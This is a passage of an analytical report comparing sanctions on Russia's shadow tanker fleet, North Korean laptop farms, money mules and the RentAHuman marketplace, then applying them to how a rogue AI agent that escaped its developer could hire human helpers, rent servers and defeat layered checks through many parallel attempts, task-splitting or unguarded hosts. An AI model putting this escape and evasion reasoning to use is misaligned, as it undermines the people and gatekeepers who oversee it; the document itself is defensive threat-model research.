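Longer European sanctions lists would probably add little. By June 2026, 862 shadow tankers had carried Russian oil since the start of 2023, and 583 of them had been sanctioned by at least one of six Western jurisdictions (KSE Institute, *What Is Left of the Shadow Fleet to Sanction?*, 2026). The institute found 194 more that the EU could still usefully list, but 46 of those carried 83% of that group's oil. The American list was missing 496 suitable ships.

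### American, European and British listings compared

*The Impact of Shadow Tanker Designations* (Katinas, Hilgenstock and Pavytska, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. It follows 144 tankers listed by the United States but not the EU, and 195 listed by the EU but not the United States, regardless of whether other countries had listed them. The arrows in the table show changes from the 180 days before a listing to the first 180 days after it took full effect, and then to the next 180 days.

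| | US-listed ships | EU-listed ships |
|---|---|---|
| Crude carried, million barrels a day | 1.71 → 0.44 → 1.02 | 2.06 → 1.53 → 1.02 |
| Refined products carried, million barrels a day | 0.47 → 0.11 → 0.04 | 0.58 → 0.26 → 0.21 |
| Average crude voyage, days | 20 → 38 → 39 | 25 → 30 → 31 |
| Crude voyages with a transfer between ships | 3% → 73% → 50% | 5% → 8% → 6% |
| Ports receiving the crude | 51 → 37 → 33 | 45 → 48 → 44 |

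Tankers' crude volumes fell abruptly, by 74%, after an American sanctions listing, and many crews began transferring cargoes to other tankers at sea, which helps to hide where the oil came from. A European listing had less effect at first, but volumes eventually halved. The ships that stayed in business mostly kept their old routes and customers.

The partial return of the US-listed ships is less certain than the table suggests. The paper's breakdown by destination implies they carried about 0.4 million barrels a day in the last period rather than 1.02 million. The governments also chose which ships to list and when, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

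Brookings' *The fading efficacy of US shadow fleet sanctions* uses separate shipping data and dates the sanctioned tankers' return later. It covers 134 of the 216 ships on the American list. Those 134 carried an average of 35 million barrels of Russian oil a month in 2023 and 2024, and 7 million in 2025. Volumes picked up in mid-2026, most clearly in July. Brookings attributes the recovery to fading fear of enforcement, since the Trump administration has added no Russian shadow tankers to the list and has seldom punished anyone for dealing with the ones already on it.

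This explanation is plausible, but the war with Iran may also explain the recovery, because it had made oil scarce by then and buyers had more to gain from taking a risk. Brookings also had incomplete data for August and could not say whether the recovery would last.

Britain's listings are the hardest to judge, because Britain and the EU mostly list the same ships. Of the 627 tankers on the British list in August 2026, at most 54 were on neither the EU nor the American list. *An update on the efficacy of sanctions against Russia* (Brooks and Harris, 2025) compared tanker activity in early 2025 with the same months of 2021. American listings were associated with a drop of about 80%, much more than British or EU listings. But each group of ships listed by only one government contained at most twelve ships, and Brooks and Harris warn that the correlations may not be causal.

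None of these studies measured freight rates, but longer voyages give a rough idea of the extra cost. Katinas and colleagues found that US-listed ships ended up moving 57% less crude per voyage day, and EU-listed ships 12% less. If a tanker costs $50,000 a day to run and carries 700,000 barrels (both figures are illustrative), a US listing would add about $1.90 to the cost of shipping a barrel, and an EU listing about 24 cents.

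Buyers' discounts have cost Russia much more than that. In November 2025, Urals, Russia's main export crude, averaged $49.49 a barrel, $14.17 below the North Sea benchmark, according to S&P Global. The gap had been $12.34 in October. Either figure is hard to attribute to one government's list of ships, because the United States had just sanctioned the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil. Brooks and Harris say those sanctions sharply reduced demand for Russian oil and widened the discount.

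### From Panama's flag to Russia's

European diplomats have had more success with flag registries than with foreign ports. According to RUSI, Panama and other cooperative registries struck off hundreds of sanctioned tankers. The tankers' owners then moved them to weaker registries or claimed a flag without permission. A false flag is cheap, but a ship flying one is legally stateless and loses the protection from boarding that a real flag gives.

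Some owners change their tankers' flags repeatedly. Of the 82 tankers that exported oil under the Russian flag in early 2026, 20 had changed flags at least six times since 2022. Since December 2025, 41 tankers have carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea, 40 of which had been sanctioned by at least one Western government. Twelve of the 41 have already switched to another flag, mainly Russia's.

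Russia had long avoided registering shadow tankers under its own flag. In late 2024, Russian-flagged ships carried only 4% of the shadow fleet's oil. Their share reached 19.5% in the first quarter of 2026, 28% in June and 44% in October. In the spring, RUSI reported that new registrations had slowed since January. It thought Russia was unlikely to register most of the fleet, because it would become responsible for old ships that might cause a disaster. The October share suggests that Russia has accepted much more of that risk than RUSI expected.

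The change makes enforcement harder. A Russian-flagged tanker has little reason to seek Western insurance, loans or safety certificates, so Western firms have fewer chances to refuse it. Boarding one could also lead to a confrontation with the Russian navy, which has begun to escort some tankers.

Brooks and Harris estimate that strictly holding countries such as Panama, Liberia and Barbados to account for ships that fly their flags could cut Russia's revenue from its Baltic ports by 14%. The potential cut shrinks with each tanker that moves to the Russian flag.

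### Boarding ships in 2026

In January 2026, American forces detained the Marinera in the North Atlantic with British support, and the French navy detained the Grinch in the Mediterranean, according to the research firm Kharon. The Marinera's owner had switched it to the Russian flag while American ships were chasing it. The American and British governments argued that a ship can't change nationality during a pursuit.

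British forces intercepted a tanker in the English Channel on June 14, and the French navy boarded another, the Deliver, off Sicily nine days later (Xinhua, *La France intercepte un pétrolier de la "flotte fantôme" russe (Macron)*, 2026). European countries have seized more than a dozen suspected shadow tankers since the start of the year (Irish, *Western allies to weigh more ship boardings to disrupt Russia's shadow fleet*, 2026).

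Authorities can board a ship without stopping it. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) traces the history of one tanker, the Midag. In May it was called the Midas, flew Panama's flag and loaded at the Russian oil port of Kozmino. The United States sanctioned it on May 19 for carrying Iranian oil. By July it had a new name, and a shipping database recorded its Zimbabwean flag as false. From mid-July to late October it stayed almost continuously off Sri Lanka.

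On November 13, EU troops slid down ropes from a helicopter onto a ship's deck in the Mediterranean. They confirmed that its flag was false, and the ship sailed on. They had boarded under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets a warship check a ship it suspects of being stateless. On December 1, an EU force in the Arabian Sea established that the Soufia 1 was stateless and then released it too. As gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026) points out, the power to check a ship's nationality does not include the power to seize the ship or its cargo.

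On December 4, ministers meeting in Paris agreed to board and inspect more ships and to share more intelligence. gCaptain reports more than 20 partner nations, while FleetLeaks' *19 Nations Pledge Enhanced Naval Boardings Against Russia's Shadow Fleet* (2026) counts 19 countries and the EU's diplomatic service. The United States is not on the published list. The agreement creates no new power to seize ships and sets no timetable. The EU's proposed 22nd sanctions package would go further by banning ships insured in Russia, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*, but all 27 member states would have to agree.

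Few shadow tankers are seized. Thirteen seizures in eleven months would be about 4% of the 342 shadow tankers operating in early 2026, or 0.08% a week. By comparison, ordinary hosting companies shut down 1.5% to 5% of MaxiDed's abusive servers each week.

The risk of seizure was much higher for ships under false flags. Their number fell from 120 to 48 in about a year, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026). If all thirteen seized ships had belonged to that group, the chance would have been between one in nine and one in four. A few seizures can therefore change the behaviour of many owners, though here many moved to a flag that is harder to challenge.

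### Separating enforcement from the oil price

Russia's oil income is a poor measure of the sanctions' effect, because the world price can change it far more than any list of sanctioned ships can. In November 2025, export revenue fell to $11.0 billion, the lowest since the start of the war, according to Dodonov and colleagues. Prices fell again in December, but revenue rose slightly because Russia exported more.

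The war with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz then pushed prices up. The United States issued waivers that let buyers take Russian oil already loaded on tankers, which offset much of the effect of sanctioning Rosneft and Lukoil. Some buyers in 2026 were therefore using these waivers rather than defying the sanctions.

By October 2026, Russia's monthly oil export revenue had reached about $21.2 billion, up about 65% from a year earlier, according to International Energy Agency figures in 24 Kanal's *Доходи Росії від експорту нафти підскочили до максимуму за п'ять місяців* (2026). Seaborne exports had fallen by 6% over the same period, so Russia was earning roughly three-quarters more per barrel, even though the EU and Britain had sanctioned many more ships.

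Tax figures can mislead in the other direction, by making sanctions look more effective than they are. Russia's budget revenue from oil and gas fell by 17% in the first nine months of 2026, but The Insider's *Russia’s oil and gas revenues fall 17% in 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to a stronger rouble and to lower production and exports amid Ukrainian attacks on oil facilities. In November, oil and gas revenue was nearly 45% higher than a year earlier because of the oil price (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia's Oil and Gas Revenue Jumps 45% in November* (2026)).

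The discount on Urals is a better measure because a rise in the world price lifts both Urals and the benchmark, but the discount also depends on how much other oil is for sale. Comparing listed and unlisted ships in the same months avoids most of these problems and gives the clearest evidence that the listings themselves had an effect. Brooks and Harris (2025) report in *More sanctions on Russian oil tankers* that the American listing of January 2025 barely moved the world oil price, so a price swing cannot explain why those ships stopped working.

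### Did the sanctions fail?

The sanctions can be read as a failure because Russia still exports its oil. It exported only 9% less by sea in early 2026 than in the spring of 2022, and ships on the EU's sanctions list carry almost half of it. The price cap has also stopped limiting the price of most Russian crude. In October 2026, Urals crude sold for more than $100 a barrel, over twice the EU's limit.

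The other reading is that the sanctions worked by costing Russia money. The cap's designers wanted the oil to flow, so steady exports don't mean the sanctions failed. The relevant measure is how much Russia earned per barrel compared with what it would have earned without sanctions. Before 2022, Urals usually sold for a dollar or two less than the North Sea benchmark. If the discount of November 2025 had applied to all the roughly 100 million barrels the shadow fleet carried each month, it would have cost Russia about $1.4 billion a month, on top of the $14 billion for the ships. This is probably an overestimate, because some grades and products sell at smaller discounts.

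The evidence supports the second reading for 2025, when revenue per barrel fell and buyers feared American penalties, but it is much weaker for 2026. The sanctions have worked more like a tax than a blockade, and a $14 discount takes more than a fifth of the price when the benchmark is at $64 but only about an eighth when it is at $110. The sanctions also did not cause all of the 2025 fall in revenue, because the world price was low that year.

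KSE's researchers can identify a tanker by number and say who manages it, which flags it has flown and which governments have listed it, so neither result came from a lack of information. The missing condition for a chokepoint is a gatekeeper willing to refuse service. Ships lost their flags or sat idle when governments found such a gatekeeper, or created one by threatening its business, but they returned to service when another registry, insurer or port was willing to accept them.

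Governments are now trying to put more of these companies at risk. On November 16, the EU sanctioned 113 people and organisations, including tanker managers, the insurer Balance and a Moscow firm that helped finance the ships (Schuler 2026, *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions*). RUSI proposes an official list of high-risk flag registries, so that banks and insurers would treat a ship's flag as a warning. A registry that depends on fees might then refuse sanctioned tankers to protect its other business, but the Russian registry would not have that reason to refuse them.

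The shadow fleet has help that few other evaders, human or AI, could count on. A government registers many of the ships and sends its navy to protect some of them, and domestic companies insure them. The fleet also has large customers whose own laws allow them to buy its oil. Indian Oil Corporation, which is majority-owned by the Indian state, was the leading identified buyer of the fleet's crude from August to October 2026. In early November, as India cut its purchases and Middle Eastern supplies recovered, sellers offered Urals at its steepest discounts in more than three years (The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Discounts Hit 3-Year High as Middle East Supplies Recover* (2026)).

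## Hiring people to act in the physical world

A rogue AI agent would have to find human helpers while hiding what it was, and any of them could turn it down or call the police. The owner of a shadow tanker, by contrast, can hire a crew openly because many countries have no law against carrying Russian oil.

### What a hired person supplies

| What the person supplies | Example | Who else can refuse |
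|---|---|---|
| Hands | Replacing a broken disk | The data centre, if the visitor is not on its list |
| Presence | Photographing a building, or taking deliveries at home | The marketplace where the agent posted the job |
| A face | Attending a job interview or a video identity check | The employer or bank that runs the check |
| A name | Signing a lease or becoming a company director | The landlord or the company registrar |
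| An account | Receiving money and passing it on | The bank |

A worker can photograph a building in an hour with little risk, but one who lends a name or a bank account stays responsible for it for months, and police can trace it to them. Workers can refuse any of these jobs, but may see no reason to if the task looks harmless.

Workers also have to trust that they will get paid. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that it is unclear whom an unpaid worker could sue if an AI agent did the hiring. A marketplace can reassure workers by holding the money in escrow until the job is done. Escrow also makes the marketplace a stronger gatekeeper, because it can freeze the payment as well as remove the job post.

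### RentAHuman's first two weeks

The most direct evidence about AI agents hiring people comes from RentAHuman, a marketplace two software developers launched for this purpose in early February 2026. Workers list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency for finished jobs, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Within two weeks, the site reported 539,000 registered workers.

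Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 job posts publicly visible on February 20. Each post had a label showing how it was submitted. People submitted 204 through the ordinary website. Another 52 came through an API key, a code that lets a program use a service directly, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. These two programmatic channels made up 32.7% of the posts.

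A post's channel does not establish whether a person or an AI agent wrote it, since people can use API keys and agents can operate websites. But many posts from programmatic channels look automated. About 42% of programmatic posts followed the previous one within a minute, compared with 17% of posts from the website. Some programmatic posts also included instructions to send results to an address that exists only on the poster's own computer, a mistake a program is much more likely to make than a person.

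One account asked for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot body, explaining, "I need a body." A third posted seven jobs asking people to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to a program. Workers could not reliably tell who was hiring them, because the site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 from programmatic channels.

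The median offer was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the posts offered less than $10. An agent that completed one freelance job at the Remote Labor Index's median price of $200 could hire eight workers at $25 each.

It is much less clear that the workers did anything for the money. The posts offered 12,049 places in total, since a single post could ask for hundreds of people, but only about 295 (2.4%) had been filled. The 295 must refer to places, because 194 of them belong to just nine posts, but one sentence in the paper compares the figure with the 303 posts, which would make the site look almost fully booked. The paper's breakdown by channel implies an even lower rate of 0.8%. Its two totals for applications also disagree, at about 30,000 and 51,000. Even the lower total means about 100 applications for every place filled.

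Posters had marked 37 jobs as completed, but 35 of those showed no place filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that posters were getting free work by letting applicants do the task as proof of interest and then closing the post. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a similar experience, in which the reporter earned nothing. These two cases can't establish how common this was, and some posters may have changed their minds. RentAHuman had attracted workers but had not shown that agents could get much done through it.

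### Screening the job posts

The two researchers separately read every post and judged whether it could support abuse. They found requests for fake accounts, impersonation, information about places or people, artificial social media activity, help with login codes, and sign-ups to collect referral bonuses. One post offered $60 an hour for 30 hours of posing as another person in job interviews and daily team meetings.

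They then wrote seven simple screening rules, based on keywords and on warning signs such as hundreds of openings at very low pay. The rules flagged 52 posts, or 17.2%, and the researchers had judged 51 of them abusive. This makes screening look easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers wrote the rules after reading the same posts and left tests and spam out of the count of false alarms. Their six categories of abuse also contain only about 35 posts in total, and the researchers do not explain why this is fewer than 51. Posters could reword their requests once a site began using such rules, as the researchers acknowledge.

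The 17.2% also does not show that AI employers behave worse than human ones. Earlier studies that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, long before AI agents could hire anyone. *Bad Job*, written by Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino for the US Federal Trade Commission, says problem tasks may be relatively more common on smaller platforms, and RentAHuman was new, small and apparently unmoderated.

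RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, claimed more than 787,000 profiles by early December 2026, 46% more than in February. It described customers choosing a worker, reviewing proof of the work and then releasing payment from escrow. *RentAHuman*, a profile by Y Combinator, the startup investor that backed the company in spring 2026, lists a team of three. It describes projects collecting data for AI and robotics companies and an experiment with a laundromat managed by AI. Neither page gives the number of tasks completed, which would measure the market much better than the number of profiles. Three people can't read many job posts, so any screening would have to be mostly automatic.

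### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea's remote IT workers are the closest human parallel to an AI agent that needs local helpers. They are skilled programmers, many living in North Korea, China or Russia, who take jobs with foreign companies under other people's names. They can do the work over the internet, but they can't present American identity documents in person or receive a company laptop at an American address. Their government takes an estimated 85–90% of what they earn, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* puts the total at $350 million to $800 million a year as of 2024.

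The workers pay people in the US to receive the laptops and keep them connected at home, so each employer sees an American location. A home with several such laptops is called a laptop farm. Some helpers also lend identities, attend interviews, give fingerprints or take drug tests.

The best-known helper is Christina Chapman of Arizona. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes her sentence. The table compares her case with those in the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* and *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*, CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*, and Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (2026).

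| Helpers | Companies deceived | Money the scheme earned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | Over 300 | Over $17 million | 8 years 6 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Over 100 | Over $5 million | 9 years; 7 years 8 months |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince | Almost 70 | $1.2 million | 18 months each |
| Oleksandr Didenko, who sold stolen identities | 40 | Not given; Didenko forfeits over $1.4 million | 5 years |
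| Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena | About 70 | Over $3 million | Arrested in 2026, not yet tried |

The helpers were cheap. Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850, according to Fortune (2025), or about 1% of what the scheme earned. The Wangs and four other American helpers received a total of nearly $700,000, about 14% of what their scheme earned. At similar shares, an agent that earned $20,000 a month under a helper's name would pay the helper between $200 and $2,800 a month, much less than the $16,000 rent for a server with eight H100 processors.

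These schemes also lasted for years. The Wangs' scheme ran from about 2021 until federal agents searched eight locations in October 2024. Prosecutors say Bostelle and Pena hosted laptops from 2019 to 2026. Most of the people arrested were helpers. Eight other people charged in the Wang case remain at large, and the US government is offering up to $5 million for information about the scheme's finances.

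### What the searches achieved

In September 2026, federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and remote-control devices. Greig reports that officers had raided nearly 30 laptop farms in 16 states the year before. The FBI's Dallas chief says in the Justice Department's *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026) that each laptop may represent one deceived company. If every device represented a job paying an illustrative $100,000 a year, the searches cut off $18.7 million a year, or 2% to 5% of CSIS's estimates of North Korean IT workers' annual income. This is probably an overestimate because some of the devices were not laptops.

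Texas Public Radio's *FBI raids North Texas homes* (2026) reports that the US attorney's office announced no arrests in connection with the seizures. Prosecutors charged Bostelle and Pena at about the same time, but did not say whether the cases were related. They did not charge a man who, according to the indictment, ran a shell company for the scheme and recruited Bostelle.

The FBI says the North Koreans have already adapted to losing laptop farms by using more of them, with fewer laptops in each. The seizures fit this account. Agents recovered more than 70 devices from eight locations in the Wang case, or about nine per location, but fewer than five per home in Texas. Spreading the laptops out limits how many one search can take, but it requires more helpers, each of whom might talk to investigators.

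There is little sign that the Texas searches left the workers short of helpers. A few weeks later, Fox News' *North Korea’s fake IT worker scheme takes dangerous turn* (2026) cited a security company that was finding one or two suspected cases a day. These cases were only suspected, and the company has an interest in reporting many of them because it sells protection against fake workers. But iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reported that researchers also expected the disruption to be short-lived.

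Controls have still made the scheme more expensive to run. The FBI says the workers use helpers for more tasks partly because employers have become better at detecting them. AI can replace only some of this help. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June that the security company Nisos had infiltrated a group that used AI in job interviews but still needed an American home for the laptops.

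Freelance marketplaces can look for signs that a helper is lending an account. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), published with foreign partners, lists several, including a payment account in a different name, one identity document behind several accounts, and unnaturally long working hours. An AI agent could easily show the last sign by working through the night. But some honest freelancers also work very long hours or share an office internet connection, and the FBI warns that aggressive screening can harm legitimate employees.

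### Money mules

North Korean workers often have an employer pay a third person, who forwards the money abroad and keeps part as a fee. Someone who lends a bank account in this way is called a money mule. Some mules know the money comes from crime, while others believe they have taken a job processing payments.

Europol, the EU's police agency, has coordinated annual operations against mules and their recruiters with police forces and banks in more than 20 countries. Its published totals for three of them are:

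| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 |

Police arrested at most 10% of the identified mules in 2021, 28% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, counting everyone arrested as a mule. The share of all mules would be lower still, because banks and police missed an unknown number. Police may choose not to arrest a mule whom criminals deceived, so a low arrest rate doesn't necessarily mean the operation failed.

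Recruiters evidently kept finding replacements, since each operation identified thousands of mules. The length of the operations and the number of banks varied, so the totals can't show whether mules became scarcer, and the drop after 2021 is not evidence that arrests deterred people.

Banks can act faster than the police, and they don't need to prove what the mule knew. A bank that sees money arrive and leave within hours can hold the payment and close the account. In Britain, banks can also record a mule on a shared fraud database for up to six years, which makes it hard for the mule to open another account. A recruiter can replace that mule, but each replacement takes time and puts another payment at risk. An agent that needed to pay for its server every month would prefer a helper whose account survived for years, so it would have reason to keep its payments small and ordinary.

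### People hired online for sabotage

Russian intelligence services and groups linked to them have recruited people online to carry out arson and surveillance in Europe since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Many did it for money and never met the person giving the orders, much like workers on a freelance site.

In December 2023, a Polish court convicted 14 members of a group that had watched railway lines carrying aid to Ukraine and prepared to derail trains. Three months later, men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl had taken the job online from the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and helped find others to carry it out. Police arrested him within weeks, while he was planning further attacks. A judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison and gave five other men shorter terms. The jury acquitted the driver, who denied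 knowing about the arson.

The recruiters kept hiring people. In May 2024, a teenager set fire to an IKEA store in Lithuania after handlers promised him €10,000 and a used car. That July, parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at depots in Germany, Poland and Britain. In November 2025, an explosion damaged a railway line in Poland, and the two main suspects left for Belarus before the police could catch them.

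Police have solved a good number of these cases, but the share of recruits caught is unknown because there is no public count of everyone hired. The known cases probably exaggerate the risk to a recruit, because the public rarely hears about someone who photographed a railway and got away with it. They also involve crimes that police will spend months investigating, whereas an agent that hired someone to replace a disk would leave no damage or victim to prompt an investigation.

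### Are people the strongest chokepoint?

LoPucki argues for keeping humans in companies because they can refuse orders and fear prison. The same is true of people an AI agent hires, who also remember what they did and can tell someone. On this view, these helpers would be the agent's weakest point, because a server or a digital token can do none of these things.

The threat of prison deters only people who know about it. Chapman's earnings worked out to about $1,700 for each month of the prison sentence. Few people would accept those terms if they expected to be caught, so the supply of helpers depends largely on people who underestimate the risk or don't realise they are committing a crime. The FBI says that some North Korean workers look for people in financial difficulty who are likely to do as asked without question. Longer sentences would probably do little to deter such people, but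 publicising the existing ones might help.

Refusal is a weak control when there are many applicants. A recruiter who hears "no" can ask the next person, and on RentAHuman there were about 100 applications for each place filled. Refusal costs the recruiter much more if the person also reports the request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent needs five helpers, half of the people it asks refuse, and each person it asks has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The agent would have to ask about ten people, and the chance that at least one reports it is

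1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If only those who took the job could report it, the chance would be 23%. People who decline the job can therefore be as useful to a defender as those who accept it.

An agent could also divide the work so that no helper sees its purpose. The RentAHuman posts about a library's opening hours looked harmless and didn't show what the answers were for. But dividing the work requires more people, so it protects the agent only if each person becomes much less likely to report the job. If the agent split the same job between 20 helpers, nobody refused, and each was 1% likely to report it, the chance of at least one report would be 18%. If each was 2% likely to report it, the chance would be 33%, higher than with five helpers.

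Some tasks can't be divided in this way. A helper who rents a server in their own name, passes the identity check and pays the bill every month knows a lot about the arrangement and can also keep the money. An agent can't sue, and it may have no other access to the bank account. North Korean workers have responded to such disputes with threats of violence, and the FBI says they have hired people to intimidate laptop hosts in person. A small agent without a state behind it would find it harder to intimidate people and would risk attracting the police.

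Workers may also not care whether their employer is an AI. Hundreds of thousands of people created profiles on RentAHuman, which openly advertised that AI agents would hire them. Accurate labels on job posts would help workers who object to AI employers, but many people on that site presumably had no objection. They might still object to working for an AI that had escaped its developer's control, if they could find out that it had.

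People are a strong chokepoint for jobs that tie their name, face or account to an agent for months, because the helper takes a serious risk and a bank or employer also checks who they are, but a weak one for short errands, where workers are cheap, replaceable and often unaware of the purpose. Police could make both kinds of helper more likely to report an agent by paying for reports. In the example with five helpers and ten people asked, raising each person's chance of reporting from 5% to 20% would raise the chance of at least one report from 40% to 89%. A reward of a few thousand dollars would be worth far more than a $25 errand, though less than Chapman's income, and police would have to sort through false reports from people hoping to collect it.

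## How far evidence from human evaders applies to an AI

The spammers, booter operators, tanker owners and laptop hosts who have tested these chokepoints were all human. A rogue AI agent would lack some of their abilities and have others that they didn't, so a control that worked badly against people might work well against an agent, or the reverse.

### What an agent can do that a person can't

The success of police in stopping people by arresting them overstates what a defender would achieve by catching one instance of an AI agent. Dylan Earl, who arranged the London warehouse fire, couldn't carry out more attacks from a cell. But an agent's plans, contacts and keys are in files, so if a host deletes one instance, a copy can continue the same plan.

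Copying may also make an agent easier to detect. Instances that run the same instructions on the same model will probably word their applications alike, choose similar suppliers and make the same mistakes, so a host that has learned to recognise one may be able to find the others. Hosting companies removed 1.5% to 5% of MaxiDed's abusive servers each week when dealing with a mixed group of customers, and they might remove near-identical agents faster.

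An agent can try many routes at once. A spammer who lost a bank could need weeks to replace it, but an agent could apply to every bank on a list in one afternoon and wait for the quickest to answer. It can also work without breaks. Seized booters took a median of 19 to 42 hours to return, and an agent with a second instance could start rebuilding within seconds. However, an agent may not stay reliable over a long job. Qu and colleagues point out that agents build on their own earlier output, so a small early error can spread and ruin the result.

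Prison can't deter an agent. This matters less than it might seem, because the threat of punishment didn't stop many of the human evaders either, such as the booter operators who returned after repeated seizures. An agent's human helpers can also still go to prison.

### What an agent lacks

Unlike an AI agent, North Korea's IT workers have bodies, and they have colleagues who can meet a broker or collect cash. An AI agent would have to hire a stranger for each of these steps, so it would probably be less successful than the North Koreans have been.

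A human evader also remains a legal person, who can contest a freeze or claim money a bank has held back. An agent can't do this itself, so it would probably lose more than spammers and launderers did when their money was frozen or held back.

The tanker evidence is the hardest to apply, because an agent acting against everyone's wishes would have no government to protect it as Russia protects its shadow fleet. Sanctions and port bans might therefore work much better against an agent's suppliers than they did against tankers. The agent could still get some protection by renting servers from a host that a government tolerates, as Aeza's customers do.

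People can also wait out a crackdown. A smuggler who has lost his business can still plan a return, but an agent can plan only while a processor runs its model. If defenders closed all its accounts at once, the agent could do nothing until somebody restarted a stored copy. The quick return of booters and bulletproof hosts is therefore weak evidence that an agent with only one or two instances would recover.

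Former partners may also refuse to deal with an agent once they know what it is. Bulletproof hosts and money launderers already expect their customers to be criminals, but they might fear that a rogue AI would attract a much larger police operation. Nobody has measured this. Some criminals would probably keep working with the agent for the money, or rob it.

### Four gates and fifty attempts

An agent's ability to keep trying can defeat a set of checks that looks strong. Suppose it needs to pass four gates to keep a server: opening an account at an exchange, opening another at a bank, passing the host's sign-up check and surviving the host's first monthly review. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the agent passes each gate half the time, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all four is

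0.5⁴ = 0.0625, or 6.25%.

That would stop most people who could afford only one or two attempts. But if the agent makes 50 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0625)⁵⁰ ≈ 96%.

An AI would need 16 attempts per success on average. At $100 an attempt for fees and borrowed identities, each success would cost $1,600, or a tenth of the monthly rent for a server with eight H100 processors.

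Gatekeepers can break the independence by warning one another. Suppose that one failed attempt in five reveals a pattern in the agent's applications, and that all the gatekeepers then refuse anything that fits the pattern. Each attempt now has a 6.25% chance of success and an 18.75% chance of setting off the warning. The agent continues until one or the other happens, so its chance of ever getting through is

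6.25 / (6.25 + 18.75) = 25%.

Further attempts hardly help, because the agent makes only four on average before it succeeds or reveals itself. Even if only one failure in 20 led to a warning, the agent's chance of success would drop from 96% to 57%.

This assumes that the agent makes its attempts one after another. If it made all 50 at once, no warning could arrive in time and its chance of success would return to 96%. The gatekeepers could then use the warning only to look for accounts they had already opened. A burst of similar applications might expose the agent sooner, but only if someone could see applications to several companies together. Competing companies have commercial and privacy reasons not to share such records, although the payment processors that served counterfeiters did share blacklists of suspected investigators.

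Defenders also need the gates to be independent. If all four check only a front person's passport, someone who satisfies the exchange will probably satisfy the bank and the host too. In the extreme case, anyone who passes one gate passes all four, and half of all attempts succeed.

One unguarded route can undo most of this protection. If another host accepts tokens and doesn't vet customers, the agent can skip the exchange, the bank and the sign-up check. Only the monthly review remains, and the chance of success per attempt rises from 6.25% to 50%. Halving the pass rate at all four gates on the original route would cut the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts from 96% to 18%, but it would not affect an agent that used the other host.

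### Agents with a sponsor

Evidence about human evaders applies most directly to an agent with a human or state sponsor, because the sponsor is a human evader. The agent can use the sponsor's name, bank account, company and credit history, so a supplier that checks for a legal person will find a real one.

A private sponsor may want a share of the earnings. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that copies itself. In the first, each copy keeps all its income in its own wallet. In the second, the copies share a wallet that the developer set up. In the third, each copy has a private wallet and pays the developer part of any surplus above a fixed amount, like a tax. The researchers expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because those give someone a reason to launch the agent.

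Those arrangements also make the agent easier to control. With a shared wallet, the developer can stop the copies by withdrawing the money, and investigators can connect them through one address. The tax slows the agent's growth. In an earlier example, an instance with a weekly surplus of $50 could pay for a new $100 instance every two weeks, or 0.5 a week. If a sponsor took half the surplus, the instance could pay for only 0.25 a week. At a removal rate of 0.4 a week, the population would then shrink instead of growing.

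A state can offer much more, since it can run the agent in its own data centres, issue identity papers to front persons and ignore foreign police. Commercial hosts and banks then have little chance to refuse the agent, and other governments have to put pressure on the state instead, for example by restricting its supply of chips. North Korea could also put agents to work through its existing network of laptop farms and token brokers. Employers would see the same borrowed identities and remote-controlled laptops as they do now, so the warning signs the FBI lists should still be useful.

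The sponsor is also a gatekeeper, since it can switch off the servers and cancel the accounts. An agent that turned against its sponsor would lose this support once the sponsor noticed and acted. But a state that lost control of an agent it built for cyberattacks might not want to admit it, and foreign companies could keep serving the agent without knowing anything was wrong.

### How long an AI would need people

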